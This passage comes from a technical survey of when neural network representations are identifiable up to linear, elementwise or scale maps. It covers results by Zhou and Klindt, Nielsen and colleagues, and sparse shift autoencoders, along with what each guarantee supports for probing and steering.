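In *Complete or Sparse*, Junze Zhou and David Klindt make the same assumption about log ratios and ask how many dimensions the representation needs. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the w_y minus their average, and let n′ be its rank, which is the number of independent directions in latent space that affect the label probabilities. Let m be the dimension of the representation.

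If m is at least n′, every global minimum of the cross-entropy loss has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z),

where A has rank n′ and the readout ignores ν(z). The part that the classifier uses is linear in the latents, while the rest can be any function. The theorem does not guarantee that A is invertible. If the labels depend on only 8 of 16 directions, A loses the other 8.

If m is smaller than n′, the optimal encoder is nonlinear except in special cases. A linear encoder with too few outputs maps some relevant direction to zero, so its predictions stay constant along that direction even though the true probabilities change. A nonlinear encoder can adjust its output from point to point. Zhou and Klindt show that such adjustments can improve on a linear encoder unless its readout gives every class the same probability, and such a readout is easy to improve.

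The tests used n′ = 8 and representations of 2 to 10 dimensions. Below 8 dimensions, a nonlinear encoder always fitted the label probabilities better than a linear one. At 8 or more, both fitted them almost perfectly.

It is unclear which case language models fall under. With tens of thousands of tokens, n′ could be far larger than the few thousand activations in a layer. Marconato and colleagues note that expressing the true distribution of text may require infinitely many dimensions. Two models' representations could still match up to a linear map in that case, because the derivation by Roeder and colleagues does not depend on the true distribution. But this would not show that either representation is linear in the latents.

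### From mixtures to single latents

Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which one can go on to separate the latents. One set applies when m = n = n′, where n is the number of latents. It requires that:

- the latents are never negative, and within each class they are independent and exponentially distributed;
- the classes are equally common, and the product of the latents' means is the same in every class;
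- the activations are never negative;
- among the best classifiers with a fixed total variance within classes, training picks the one with the smallest average squared activation, called its energy.

Each activation is then one latent multiplied by a positive constant.

The proof starts from h(z) = Az with A invertible. Since no latent or activation can be negative, no entry of A can be negative. Mixing latents therefore raises the energy at a fixed variance, so minimising energy at that variance rules out every mixture. For example, suppose two latents are exponential with mean 1 in some class, and so have variance 1. An activation equal to z_1 has energy 1 + 1² = 2. The mixture (z_1 + z_2)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its energy is 1 + 2 = 3.

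In simulations with five latents, the activations slowly came to match single latents. Only 3 of 10 runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reached a correlation of 0.90 between activations and their matching latents within a million steps, but all 10 did with enough weight decay. Zhou and Klindt then relaxed the assumptions one at a time.

| Condition | Average correlation with matching latents |
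|---|---|
| All assumptions, with weight decay | 0.994 |
| Activations can be negative | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |
| Each latent's sign flips with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Each latent's sign flips with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |

The proof relies on non-negative activations, but this requirement mattered little once there was weight decay. Whether the latents were non-negative mattered a great deal, so the theorem is a poor guide to concepts with two opposite poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, unless each pole counts as a separate latent.

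The other set of conditions suits sparse autoencoders. It requires that at most k latents are nonzero on any input, that the labels depend on the latents only through a smaller set of measurements A\*z, and that A\* maps no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero. If the representation has at least n′ dimensions, the learned matrix A maps exactly the same vectors to zero as A\* does. Two different latent vectors with at most k nonzero entries each therefore can't have the same Az, because A would then map their difference to zero, and that difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. One can then find z by looking for the sparsest vector that A maps to Az.

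This last step assumes A is known, but a sparse autoencoder must learn its dictionary. In an experiment with 16 latents and 8 dimensions, a supervised sparse decoder recovered the latents almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true latents when one latent was active at a time, and did much worse when two or three were active.

### Next-token prediction and discrete concepts

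Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a result for language models in which the latents are discrete concepts, such as topic or tone. Let c_1, …, c_ℓ be all the possible combinations of concept values. The representation is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c_1 | x), …, log p(c_ℓ | x)] + b.

Besides diversity, the theorem requires that the context and next token together nearly determine the concepts, and that, for a suitable set of tokens, replacing one with another changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. Liu and colleagues allow the concepts to depend on each other in any way.

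The representation is linear in the log probabilities of concepts, not in their values. If formality is a concept with two values, moving along a direction in f(x) can make "formal" more probable given the text, but that direction doesn't necessarily measure how formal the text is. A short, neutral email and one that oddly mixes formal and informal language could both give "formal" a probability near one half.

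The vector of log probabilities has one entry for each combination of concept values, and the number of combinations doubles with each added binary concept. Thirteen binary concepts have 8,192 combinations, so for a model with 4,096 activations, A has more columns than rows and is not invertible. The result explains why concepts can appear as directions, but it does not guarantee that one can recover the probability of each combination from f(x).

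### What a linear guarantee supports

Suppose ẑ = Az with A invertible. Linear probes then transfer between equivalent representations. Once we estimate the matrix relating two networks from their activations on the same inputs, we can use it to convert any linear probe for one network into a probe for the other, without new labels. The map also preserves whether offsets are equal or parallel. Adding αv to ẑ changes z by αA⁻¹v from any starting point, so doubling α doubles the change, which elementwise identification does not guarantee.

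The guarantee does not reveal which direction corresponds to which concept. Let e_k be the vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. Steering on recovered coordinate k replaces ẑ with ẑ + αe_k, so the true latents change by

A⁻¹(ẑ + αe_k) − A⁻¹ẑ = α·A⁻¹e_k.

This is α times column k of A⁻¹. Every latent with a nonzero entry in that column changes, and for a typical matrix none of the entries is zero.

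Steering along a coordinate can change other latents even when that coordinate is a perfect readout of one latent. Let ẑ_1 = size and ẑ_2 = size + brightness. Raising ẑ_1 by 1 while holding ẑ_2 fixed makes the plate larger by 1 and dimmer by 1, since the sum has to stay the same. To change size alone, one must steer along (1, 1), whereas the probe that reads size has weights (1, 0).

A linear map can also change the cosine between two directions. In this example, the directions for size and brightness are at right angles in the true latents, but in the recovered coordinates they become (1, 1) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. If representations are identified only up to a linear map, a low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore not evidence that the concepts are independent.

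Paired data can identify the direction of a steering vector, which the theorem leaves undetermined. If two inputs differ only in size, the difference between their representations is a multiple of the steering vector for size, whatever A is. This requires pairs known to differ in a single latent. Sparse Shift Autoencoders, covered in the next section, instead use pairs that differ in a few unknown concepts.

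### Intermediate layers

The derivation by Roeder and colleagues covers only the layer just before the linear readout, while researchers often probe and steer in the middle of a network. Nelson and colleagues extend the idea to earlier layers. Split a network into an early part f and a late part g, and suppose that every training run gives the same output g(f(x)). Suppose also that g changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. The early representations of two runs then match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

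ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. If g and g′ are the late parts of the two runs, the map from one early representation to the other first applies g and then undoes g′. If neither distorts distances much, their combination doesn't either, so it must be close to a rigid motion.

The bound shrinks slowly as L falls. When L = 0.01, no distance changes by more than about 1%, but the square root is still 0.14. Reducing it to 0.014 requires an L about a hundred times smaller. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. It also fails if the late layers map neighbouring activations to the same output, which may well happen in a network that discards irrelevant detail. Limiting the distortion brought the representations of different runs closer together in small autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits.

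They also compared independently trained networks, measuring the leftover error as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Alignment | Pythia-160M | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching activations one to one | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| Rigid map with one scale factor | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Any linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |
| Unsupervised alignment by linear ICA | 0.202 | 0.312 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of GPT-style models excellent. But for Pythia, the best linear map removes only 40% of the error that remains after matching activations one to one. Whether an error of 0.131 is small also depends on the typical distance between points, which can be much less than the diameter in a space with many dimensions.

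The last row shows an attempt to remove the mixing with linear ICA, which can work if the hidden components are independent and non-Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues prove that a small initial error stays small. ICA achieved a quarter of the best rigid map's improvement for Pythia and about 40% for ResNet-18. If the process that generates the data also nearly preserves distances and the network reconstructs its inputs perfectly, the components ICA finds are close to the true latents.

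### Close but unequal predictions

No two trained networks have exactly the same distribution, so the theorems are useful in practice only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly linear relations between representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this can fail when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which cross-entropy training minimises.

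Improbable outputs cause the trouble. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. This adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence, because the divergence weights each output by its probability. But the derivation of the linear map uses log ratios, and the log ratio of this token to a common one differs by 6.9 between the models.

Nielsen and colleagues construct two models whose output distributions can be made almost identical while their representations stay far from linearly related. In the first model, inputs with the same label form a cluster near that label's output vector. The second model shuffles the output vectors among the labels and moves the clusters with them. Both models give the right label the highest probability, but they rank the wrong labels differently. Lengthening the output vectors raises the right label's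 probability in both models, so the different rankings hardly affect the distributions. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between their representations, which is 1 when they are linearly related, never exceeded 0.001.

When each input has a single label, two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to zero loss even though no linear map relates their representations. Much training text is similar, because a long passage rarely occurs twice and so usually has only one observed next word.

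Nielsen and colleagues found a similar reshuffling in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the truck cluster lay between the clusters for cars and ships, and in another it lay between those for cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their distributions were not nearly equal even though their accuracy was. The representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves each cluster few possible neighbours.

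Nielsen and colleagues give a guarantee for a stricter measure of closeness, which compares log probabilities without weighting them by how likely each output is. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, the dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of activations and a dissimilarity of 0 means linearly equivalent. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0001 for 4,096 activations. Even the CIFAR-10 networks, with M = 2, were too far apart for it to apply. On simulated data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations, so large models may have more similar representations than the worst case suggests.

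### Linear readouts inside the network

Saurez and colleagues argue from the transformer's architecture that whatever its linear steps read must be linearly available. The argument also covers intermediate layers, because attention heads pass information on through linear maps. Their theorem shows that the information such a readout uses lies along a single direction, which is the same in every context.

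But the theorem assumes that the feature is linearly readable and describes the form that such a feature takes. It can't establish that a particular feature, such as formality, is linearly readable. It also compares contexts within one network, so it does not imply that two networks agree.

Saurez and colleagues go further and argue that a word's own representation gives the direction of its concept, so that the token "France" points roughly the same way as the direction that a phrase like "the country of the Eiffel Tower" activates. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the names of countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions with descriptions that omit those names. In 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the category, the name had a higher cosine similarity with descriptions of its own class than with those of other classes. Since a linear map can change cosines, an equivalent representation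 might give different percentages. The result is evidence about Llama's own coordinates, and testing whether it holds more widely would require other networks.

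## Assumptions and data that fix the scale of each latent

To claim that doubling the steering strength doubles the change in size and leaves brightness alone, a researcher needs latents identified up to scale. Identification up to elementwise maps is not enough, because each latent may still be transformed by an unknown nonlinear function. Identification up to an affine map is not enough either, because the latents may still be mixed. Further assumptions or data can solve either problem. Each must specify what counts as an equal step, whether through the map f, the distribution of the latents, measured values or effects on some outcome.

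### Restrictions on the map from latents to data

Suppose a theorem has already identified independent latents up to order and smooth elementwise maps h_i. A map preserves volume if its matrix of derivatives has a determinant of 1 or −1 everywhere. If the true f and the learned one both preserve volume, so does the composite map h from true to recovered latents. The determinant of an elementwise map is the product of its slopes, up to sign, so

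|h_1′(z_1)|·|h_2′(z_2)|·…·|h_n′(z_n)| = 1

for all values of the latents. Changing z_1 alone leaves the other factors as they were, so the slope of h_1 must be constant, and the same goes for every other latent. Each h_i is therefore a straight line. The individual scales remain unknown, since doubling size and halving brightness preserves volume.

Once the latents are separate, assuming they are Gaussian gives the same result without volume preservation. A continuous invertible map that turns one normal variable into another must match their percentiles, in the same order or in reverse. A straight line relates the percentiles of any two normal distributions, so the map must be affine.

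Volume preservation does not separate the latents. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf prove in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that independent latents are not identifiable, even in a weaker, local sense, when the mixing map is assumed only to preserve volume. For example, rotating independent Gaussian latents with equal variances preserves both volume and their distribution. The assumption also depends on how the data are recorded. If f preserves volume, replacing one observed variable with its logarithm generally gives a map that does not.

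The same paper also has a positive result for conformal maps, which preserve angles. Equal small steps in size and brightness from the same point must change the data by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, though the amount may vary from point to point. If there are three or more independent latents, at most one of them Gaussian, and their densities meet a mild condition, the data determine the latents up to order, sign, shift and a single shared scale factor. An elementwise map can change only the sign, shift and shared scale because conformality requires |h_1′(z_1)| = |h_2′(z_2)| for every z_1 and z_2, so both slopes must be constant.

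It is hard to see why a centimetre of size and a unit of brightness should change a photograph equally. Buchholz and colleagues show in a corollary that if this assumption is relaxed, so that f can first stretch each latent by an unknown smooth function, the guarantee weakens to identification up to elementwise maps.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, assume that f is piecewise affine, like a network with ReLU activations, and that the latents follow a mixture of Gaussians with an unknown number of components. If f is also one-to-one on at least part of its range, and at most a negligible set of its outputs each come from infinitely many latent vectors, the data determine the latent distribution up to an affine map. If f is continuous and one-to-one everywhere, the data also determine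 f up to an affine map.

To see why, take two such models of the same data. On a small enough patch, both decoders are affine and one-to-one, so an affine map turns one model's latents into the other's there. A Gaussian mixture has an analytic density, so its values on any small patch determine it everywhere. The same affine map must therefore relate the two latent distributions over the whole space. Without further assumptions, the latents can't be identified more precisely than this, because an affine map turns a Gaussian mixture into another Gaussian mixture, and the decoder f can undo the map and remain piecewise affine.

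Narrowing the ambiguity from an affine map to a rescaling of each latent requires two more conditions. The latents must be independent within each component, and for some pair of components, the ratio of a latent's variance in one to its variance in the other must differ from latent to latent. Suppose size and brightness both have variance 1 in one group of plates, and variances 4 and 9 in another. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees leaves them uncorrelated in the first group but gives them a covariance of 2.5 in the second, which violates independence. If the second group's variances were 4 and 4, the rotation would go undetected.

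The result can fail if f folds the latent space. With f(z) = |z|, clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 produce the same data as clusters centred at −2, 1 and 3, provided the clusters have equal weights and variances. The gaps between centres are 1 and 4 in the first case and 3 and 2 in the second, so no affine map relates them.

A more serious concern is that the model's flexibility weakens the theorem's guarantee on finite data. Kivva and colleagues point out that their model can approximate any distribution, so its assumptions do not reduce its expressive power. But a ReLU network with enough pieces can approximate a logarithm as closely as one likes, and a mixture with enough components can do the same for the distribution of log sizes. A model built on log size could then fit a finite dataset about as well as one built on size, even though the theorem rules out an exact tie. Kivva and colleagues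 leave open how much data their result requires and how robust it is. They also caution that a ReLU decoder is a choice of estimator and may not reflect how real data arise.

Across ten training runs of a mixture-based autoencoder on images of handwritten digits, the learned coordinates had an average correlation of 0.70 between runs, or 0.91 after a linear alignment. This is evidence that training is fairly stable up to a linear map, but it does not test whether the learned coordinates have the right scale.

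### A linear model of activations over time

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, apply the idea to language models. They treat the activations at token t as a linear function of latents, a_t = Az_t, and model the latents as

z_t = Σ_τ B_τ z_(t−τ) + Mz_t + ε_t.

The matrices B_τ describe the influence of earlier tokens, M describes influences among latents at the same token, and ε_t is independent noise. The proof starts from an earlier theorem that allows nonlinear maps and identifies the latents up to elementwise maps. That theorem requires smooth and positive densities, enough variation in how the past affects the present, sparse relations among the latents, and a learned model with as few relations as possible. Here the true and learned maps to activations are both linear, so the map from the true latents to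 the learned ones is linear as well as elementwise and can only reorder and rescale them.

The time structure separates the latents, but the linearity comes entirely from assuming a_t = Az_t. Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are internally nonlinear and defend linearity as a useful and tractable approximation. The theorem's condition on variation involves third derivatives of a log density, which are zero for a linear model with Gaussian noise, so the theorem does not cover that case.

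On synthetic data with 128 to 1,024 latents, the recovered latents had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. A nonlinear method that Song and colleagues tried for comparison ran out of memory above 200 latents. They also trained their model on Pythia-160M, which has 768 activations per layer. Most of their examples come from a version with 3,072 features. The theorem does not apply to those features, because no linear map from 3,072 latents to 768 activations is invertible.

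The relations they found are plausible. In legal text, a feature for "appeals" leads to one for "affirmed", and a feature for nationality adjectives leads to one for the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. But even under the theorem, the size of such a coefficient would depend on arbitrary scales, as average treatment effects between latents do. Rescaling does not change whether a link exists, but comparing the strengths of two links would require putting the features on a common scale, for example by giving each a variance of 1.

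### Pairs that differ in a few concepts

Sparse Shift Autoencoders learn from differences between texts instead of the texts themselves. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three concepts and share a shape and an object. The method doesn't need labels that identify the changed concepts.

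Let δ be the difference between the activations of the two texts. The theory makes these assumptions:

- Activations are linear in the concepts, a = Az.
- The concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there are at most as many of them as there are activations.
- The changes in these concepts span every direction in concept space.
- For each varying concept, the pairs that leave it fixed include, between them, changes in all the others.
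- Given which concepts change, the amounts of change have a joint probability density.

The method trains an affine encoder r and an affine decoder q to minimise

E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖², subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries. In practice, Joshi and colleagues replace the count with the sum of absolute values, which is easier to optimise. Their first proposition, which needs only the first three assumptions, concerns training without the constraint. The encoder's output is then the vector of true concept changes multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix L. Their second proposition adds the constraint, with β set to the average number of concepts that change. Under all five assumptions, L can then only reorder and rescale.

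A counting argument explains the second result. Because L is invertible, we can match each output with a different concept that has a nonzero weight in it. If an output contains only its matched concept, it is nonzero exactly as often as that concept changes. If it contains another concept, it is also nonzero when the other concept changes and the matched one stays fixed, which the fourth assumption ensures sometimes happens. Any mixing therefore raises the average count above β.

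The fifth assumption prevents changes from cancelling out. Suppose that two concepts change by (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), equally often. Representing these changes with the correct directions takes 1, 1 and 2 nonzero entries. If an autoencoder instead uses (1, 0) and (1, 1) as its directions, it takes 1, 2 and 1, since (0, 1) is the second direction minus the first. The totals are equal, so sparsity does not distinguish the two sets of directions, but steering along (1, 1) would change both concepts. With continuous amounts of change, a shift such as (1, 0.7) would need two entries either way. Concepts with two values, such as English or French, always change by the same amount, so they do not satisfy this assumption.

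When the assumptions hold, each column of the decoder is a steering vector for one concept. Adding α times that column changes the concept by αλ from any starting point, where λ is an unknown constant. Because the method uses only differences, it cannot determine where a concept's zero point is.

But this even spacing follows from the first assumption, which cannot be tested by training. If the network stores the logarithm of size along one direction, a pair with sizes 1 and 2 has the same δ as a pair with sizes 10 and 20. The autoencoder reconstructs both perfectly, meets the sparsity constraint and recovers log size. A researcher who took its output for size would conclude that each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to size, when it multiplies size by a fixed factor.

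A latent that curves through activation space is easier to notice. If the network represents size s as (s, s²), equal changes in s shift the activations in different directions depending on the starting size, so a single direction cannot reconstruct all the shifts. However, an autoencoder with spare outputs would represent them as changes in two concepts. Sparse Shift Autoencoders can therefore remove mixing from a linear representation, but they cannot be used to show that a representation is linear.

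Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the average correlation between labelled concepts and the learned coordinates that match them best.

| Data | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | Best standard SAE | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
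| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The clearest gain from using pairs is in separating correlated concepts, which standard autoencoders tend to merge. On refusal, the lead over the best standard autoencoder is smaller than the reported spread of 0.04. Testing with labels such as "English" and "French" also cannot show whether the values of a graded concept are spaced correctly.

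A steering vector for turning English into French, learned from words for occupations, transferred better to household objects than vectors from standard autoencoders did. Across methods, a higher correlation with the labels generally went with more accurate steering. But when Joshi and colleagues gave the encoder more outputs than there were varying concepts, the correlation fell substantially while steering accuracy rose, so better identification may not fully explain why the method steers well. They describe their evidence as preliminary and do not claim that the method always beats standard autoencoders.

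Real text may also violate the second assumption. Joshi and colleagues suggest forming pairs by sampling any two prompts, but two arbitrary passages may differ in many ways, and the concepts that vary across a dataset could outnumber the activations.

### Many tasks and interventions

Measured outcomes from several tasks can replace pairs. In *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023) train one network on many regression tasks, such as predicting different properties of molecules. They assume each task's target is a weighted sum of the latents plus noise. If there are n latents and n tasks with linearly independent weight vectors, the shared representation matches the latents up to a linear map.

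A second stage removes the mixing. It assumes that in each task, some latents cause the target and the others are effects of it, and that this division varies between tasks. Under a Gaussian model of these relations, the latents are identifiable up to order and scale. The linear targets still determine the spacing of each latent's values. If every target were linear in log size, the network would recover log size.

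Interventions can also fix the scale of each latent, even when f is only assumed to be smooth and one-to-one. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the latents influence each other linearly with Gaussian noise. It uses one dataset without interventions and others that each involve an intervention on a single latent, with every latent covered at least once. Nobody needs to know which latent each intervention affected.

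Dividing the density of the data under an intervention by their density without it cancels the unknown stretching by f. Because the latents are Gaussian, the logarithm of this ratio is a quadratic function of them. The same holds in any other model that fits the data, and Buchholz and colleagues show that the two models' latents must then be linearly related. If each intervention also cuts its target latent off from its usual causes, only the latents' order and scale remain unknown. Interventions that only change how a latent depends on its causes can leave the latents mixed.

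Such data exist in genetics, where researchers can switch off individual genes. For the formality of emails, one would need collections of emails in which something other than the usual causes set the formality. The Gaussian assumption fixes the scale here, much as the assumption of exponential latents did in Zhou and Klindt's theorem about single activations.

### Matching percentiles to a known distribution

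If we know how a latent is distributed, its ranks are enough to recover its values. Let F(z) be the share of plates with size at most z, and G(ẑ) the share with a recovered value at most ẑ. When h is continuous and increasing, each plate has the same percentile on both scales, so G(ẑ) = F(z) and

z = F⁻¹(G(ẑ)).

When h is decreasing, 1 − G replaces G. One pair of plates whose order we know tells us which formula to use.

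The answer depends heavily on F. The table converts four percentiles into values under three possible distributions.

| Percentile | Standard normal | Exponential with mean 1 | Uniform from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9 | −1.00 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50.0 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 84.1 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 0.84 |
| 97.7 | 2.00 | 3.77 | 0.98 |

Under the normal distribution, the step from the median to the 84.1st percentile is as large as the step from the 84.1st to the 97.7th. Under the exponential, the second step is about 1.7 times as large as the first, and under the uniform it is about 0.4 times as large. The plates and their ranks are the same in all three columns, so the assumed distribution sets the scale.

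We cannot tell from the recovered values which scale is right. Buchholz and colleagues note in their paper on function classes that the same formula turns any latent with a bounded density into a standard normal variable. For one family of maps, they fix the scale by convention, giving every latent a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which leaves only the order and direction of the latents unknown. Using standard normal latents in a generative model is a similar convention, so the bell shape of the recovered latents is not evidence that the real quantity is normal.

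Percentile matching is well justified when F is known, for example when an experimenter drew the sizes of synthetic plates from a chosen distribution, or when a census gives the ages of the population from which a random sample comes. The sample must also follow F. If plate sizes are uniform from 0 to 1 in the population and a dataset contains only the larger half, the dataset's median plate has size 0.75, but the formula assigns it 0.5.

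### Labelled anchors

An anchor is an input for which we know the latent's true value, such as a plate measured with a ruler. If each latent is identified up to scale and shift, two anchors with different values determine both. If the latents are identified only up to an affine map, each one is a weighted sum of the n recovered coordinates plus a constant, so n + 1 suitably varied anchors determine the weights and the constant. Finding them amounts to fitting a linear probe to the measured values.

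When a latent is identified only up to an elementwise map, anchors restrict the values between them but don't determine them. Suppose the recovered latent is the logarithm of size, and we have measured plates of sizes 1, 4 and 9, with recovered values of 0, 1.39 and 2.20. A plate with a recovered value of 0.69 must have a size between 1 and 4. Linear interpolation between these two anchors gives 2.5, but the true size is 2. Measuring one plate of size 2 would remove this error.

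The spacing between anchors therefore limits the error. If neighbouring anchors have true sizes 1 apart, using their midpoint to estimate any size between them gives an error of at most 0.5 for any continuous h. The error has no limit beyond the last anchor, so measurements up to size 9 cannot justify a claim about steering a plate to size 20. The jumps in density that identify quantized factors also mark fixed points, but they do not determine the distances between those points without measured values.

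Measurements usually contain errors, so neighbouring anchors may appear out of order. Isotonic regression corrects for this, and with enough anchors throughout the range it recovers the curve from ẑ to z. Fitting a smooth monotone curve requires fewer anchors but assumes something about the curve's shape between them.

The anchors' scale carries over to the result, so a curve fitted to readers' ratings of formality inherits any uneven spacing in those ratings. True values may also be unavailable, as Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out for disaster losses. They turn to proxies, such as sensor readings, that the reporting process does not affect. A proxy can anchor a scale only if we know how it varies with the latent, because a sensor with an unknown nonlinear response would add another unknown curve.

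### Effects that add

Rankings alone can sometimes produce an equally spaced scale. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* credits Gérard Debreu (1960) and Duncan Luce and John Tukey (1964) with introducing additive conjoint measurement, which constructs scales for two variables from how they trade off against each other.

Suppose size and brightness both affect how much buyers like a plate, and we know only how buyers rank the combinations. We fix two levels of brightness, dim and bright, and choose a starting size s_0. We then find the size s_1 at which buyers like a dim plate exactly as much as a bright one of size s_0, and the size s_2 at which they like a dim plate exactly as much as a bright one of size s_1. If the effects of size and brightness add, the steps from s_0 to s_1 and from s_1 to s_2 have equal effects on liking, because each makes up for the same difference in brightness.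 Repeating this gives a scale for size. Recording log size instead of size changes the labels on the plates but not which plates buyers like equally.

The standard theory requires that both variables affect the outcome, along with these conditions:

- The ranking is consistent and covers every combination.
- If one size ranks above another at some brightness, it does so at every brightness, and the same holds with the two variables exchanged.
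- If (a, x) ranks at least as high as (b, y), and (b, z) at least as high as (c, x), then (a, z) ranks at least as high as (c, y). The name for this is double cancellation.
- A suitable change in one variable can offset any change in the other.
- Enough equal steps eventually exceed any given difference.

The ranking then follows φ(size) + ψ(brightness) for some functions φ and ψ. These functions are unique up to a separate shift for each and a shared positive scale factor, so each variable has an interval scale.

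Double cancellation is what makes additivity testable. In the table below, price always rises with size and with brightness.

| | Brightness 1 | Brightness 2 | Brightness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Size 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Size 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Size 1 with brightness 2 costs more than size 2 with brightness 1 (3 versus 2), and size 2 with brightness 3 costs more than size 3 with brightness 2 (8 versus 7). If an increasing transformation of price made the effects of size and brightness additive, it would follow that size 1 with brightness 3 costs more than size 3 with brightness 1. But it costs less (5 versus 6), so no such transformation exists.

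When the conditions do hold, they give a scale on which effects on this particular outcome add, and another outcome may give a different scale. If we rank rectangular trays by perimeter, widening a tray from 1 to 2 has the same effect on its rank as lengthening it from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3, so lengths 1, 2 and 3 are equally spaced. If we rank the same trays by area, widening a tray from 1 to 2 has the same effect as lengthening it from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 4, so lengths 1, 2 and 4 are equally spaced. Similarly, an additive decoder still leaves each latent identified only up to an unknown elementwise map, because the scale on which the latent's effects add may differ from the latent's own scale.

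Even for a single outcome, addition is partly a convention. Luce and Narens (1983) observe that classical physics represents such rankings by products, and that taking logarithms turns the products into equally satisfactory sums. In the product form, a scale can be multiplied by any positive constant or raised to any positive power, so length and length squared are interchangeable.

One could try this on a network by setting two recovered latents to chosen values and finding combinations that give some answer the same probability. Exact trade-offs are easier to find because recovered latents can take intermediate values. With only a few levels and no exact ties, a ranking of combinations restricts the spacing between levels but doesn't fix it. For example, if buyers prefer a small bright plate to a medium dim one, the step from small to medium is smaller than the step from dim to bright,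 but the ranking doesn't determine how much smaller.

### What each practice requires

The table gives the weakest guarantee that supports each claim. Where a claim names a latent, we assume that we know which recovered coordinate corresponds to it.

| Claim | Least sufficient assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A latent is above a cutoff | Elementwise, with continuous maps | Labelled inputs close to the cutoff on both sides |
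| Steering moves a latent to its 84th percentile | Elementwise, with continuous maps | A reference sample and one pair whose order is known |
| The same change in one latent gives the same offset in different contexts | Elementwise | Pairs that differ only in that latent, with the same start and end values |
| A property is linear in the latents | Affine | Measured values of the property, some of them kept for testing |
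| Doubling the strength doubles the change in the whole latent vector | Affine | Whatever the affine theorem requires, such as diverse outputs |
| Doubling the strength doubles the change in one latent and leaves the others alone | Scale | Sparse pairs, varied tasks or interventions |
| A property depends more on one latent than on another, per standard deviation | Scale | Measured values of the property and a reference sample |
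| A given strength adds 2 cm to size | Scale, with a known factor | Two plates of known, different sizes |
| One plate is twice as large as another | Scale, with a known zero | An input at which the latent is zero, or two anchors |
| Two latents have additive effects on an outcome | Elementwise, with a stated scale for the outcome | Outcomes for every combination of the values in question |

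## Checking how far a representation is identified

An identification theorem applies to a trained encoder only if its assumptions hold and training comes close to the optimum, so researchers also check encoders directly. They can score an encoder against the true latents when the data is synthetic, but the true latents are unknown for language models, so researchers have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

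### What each score tests

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true latent with a different recovered latent so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs. A score of 1 indicates identification up to scale if the correlation is Pearson, and up to monotone elementwise maps if it is Spearman, which uses only ranks. Linear R² is the share of variance in the true latents explained by a linear regression on all the recovered latents, so a value of 1 indicates affine identification. A high R² from a flexible regression shows only that the recovered latents still contain the information about the true ones.

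Suppose z is uniform on [−1, 1] and the recovered latent is ẑ = z³. The Pearson correlation is

E[z⁴]/√(E[z²]·E[z⁶]) = (1/5)/√(1/3 · 1/7) ≈ 0.917.

Linear R² is 0.84, the square of the Pearson correlation, and the Spearman correlation is 1. The table adds a second, independent latent with the same distribution.

| Recovered latents | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3z_1, −z_2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
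| (z_1³, z_2³) | 0.917 | 1 | 0.84 |
| (z_1 + z_2, z_1 − z_2) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1 |

Steering can be very uneven even when the correlation is as high as 0.917. Raising ẑ from 0 to 0.125 moves z by 0.5, while the same increase from 0.875 to 1 moves z by only 0.04.

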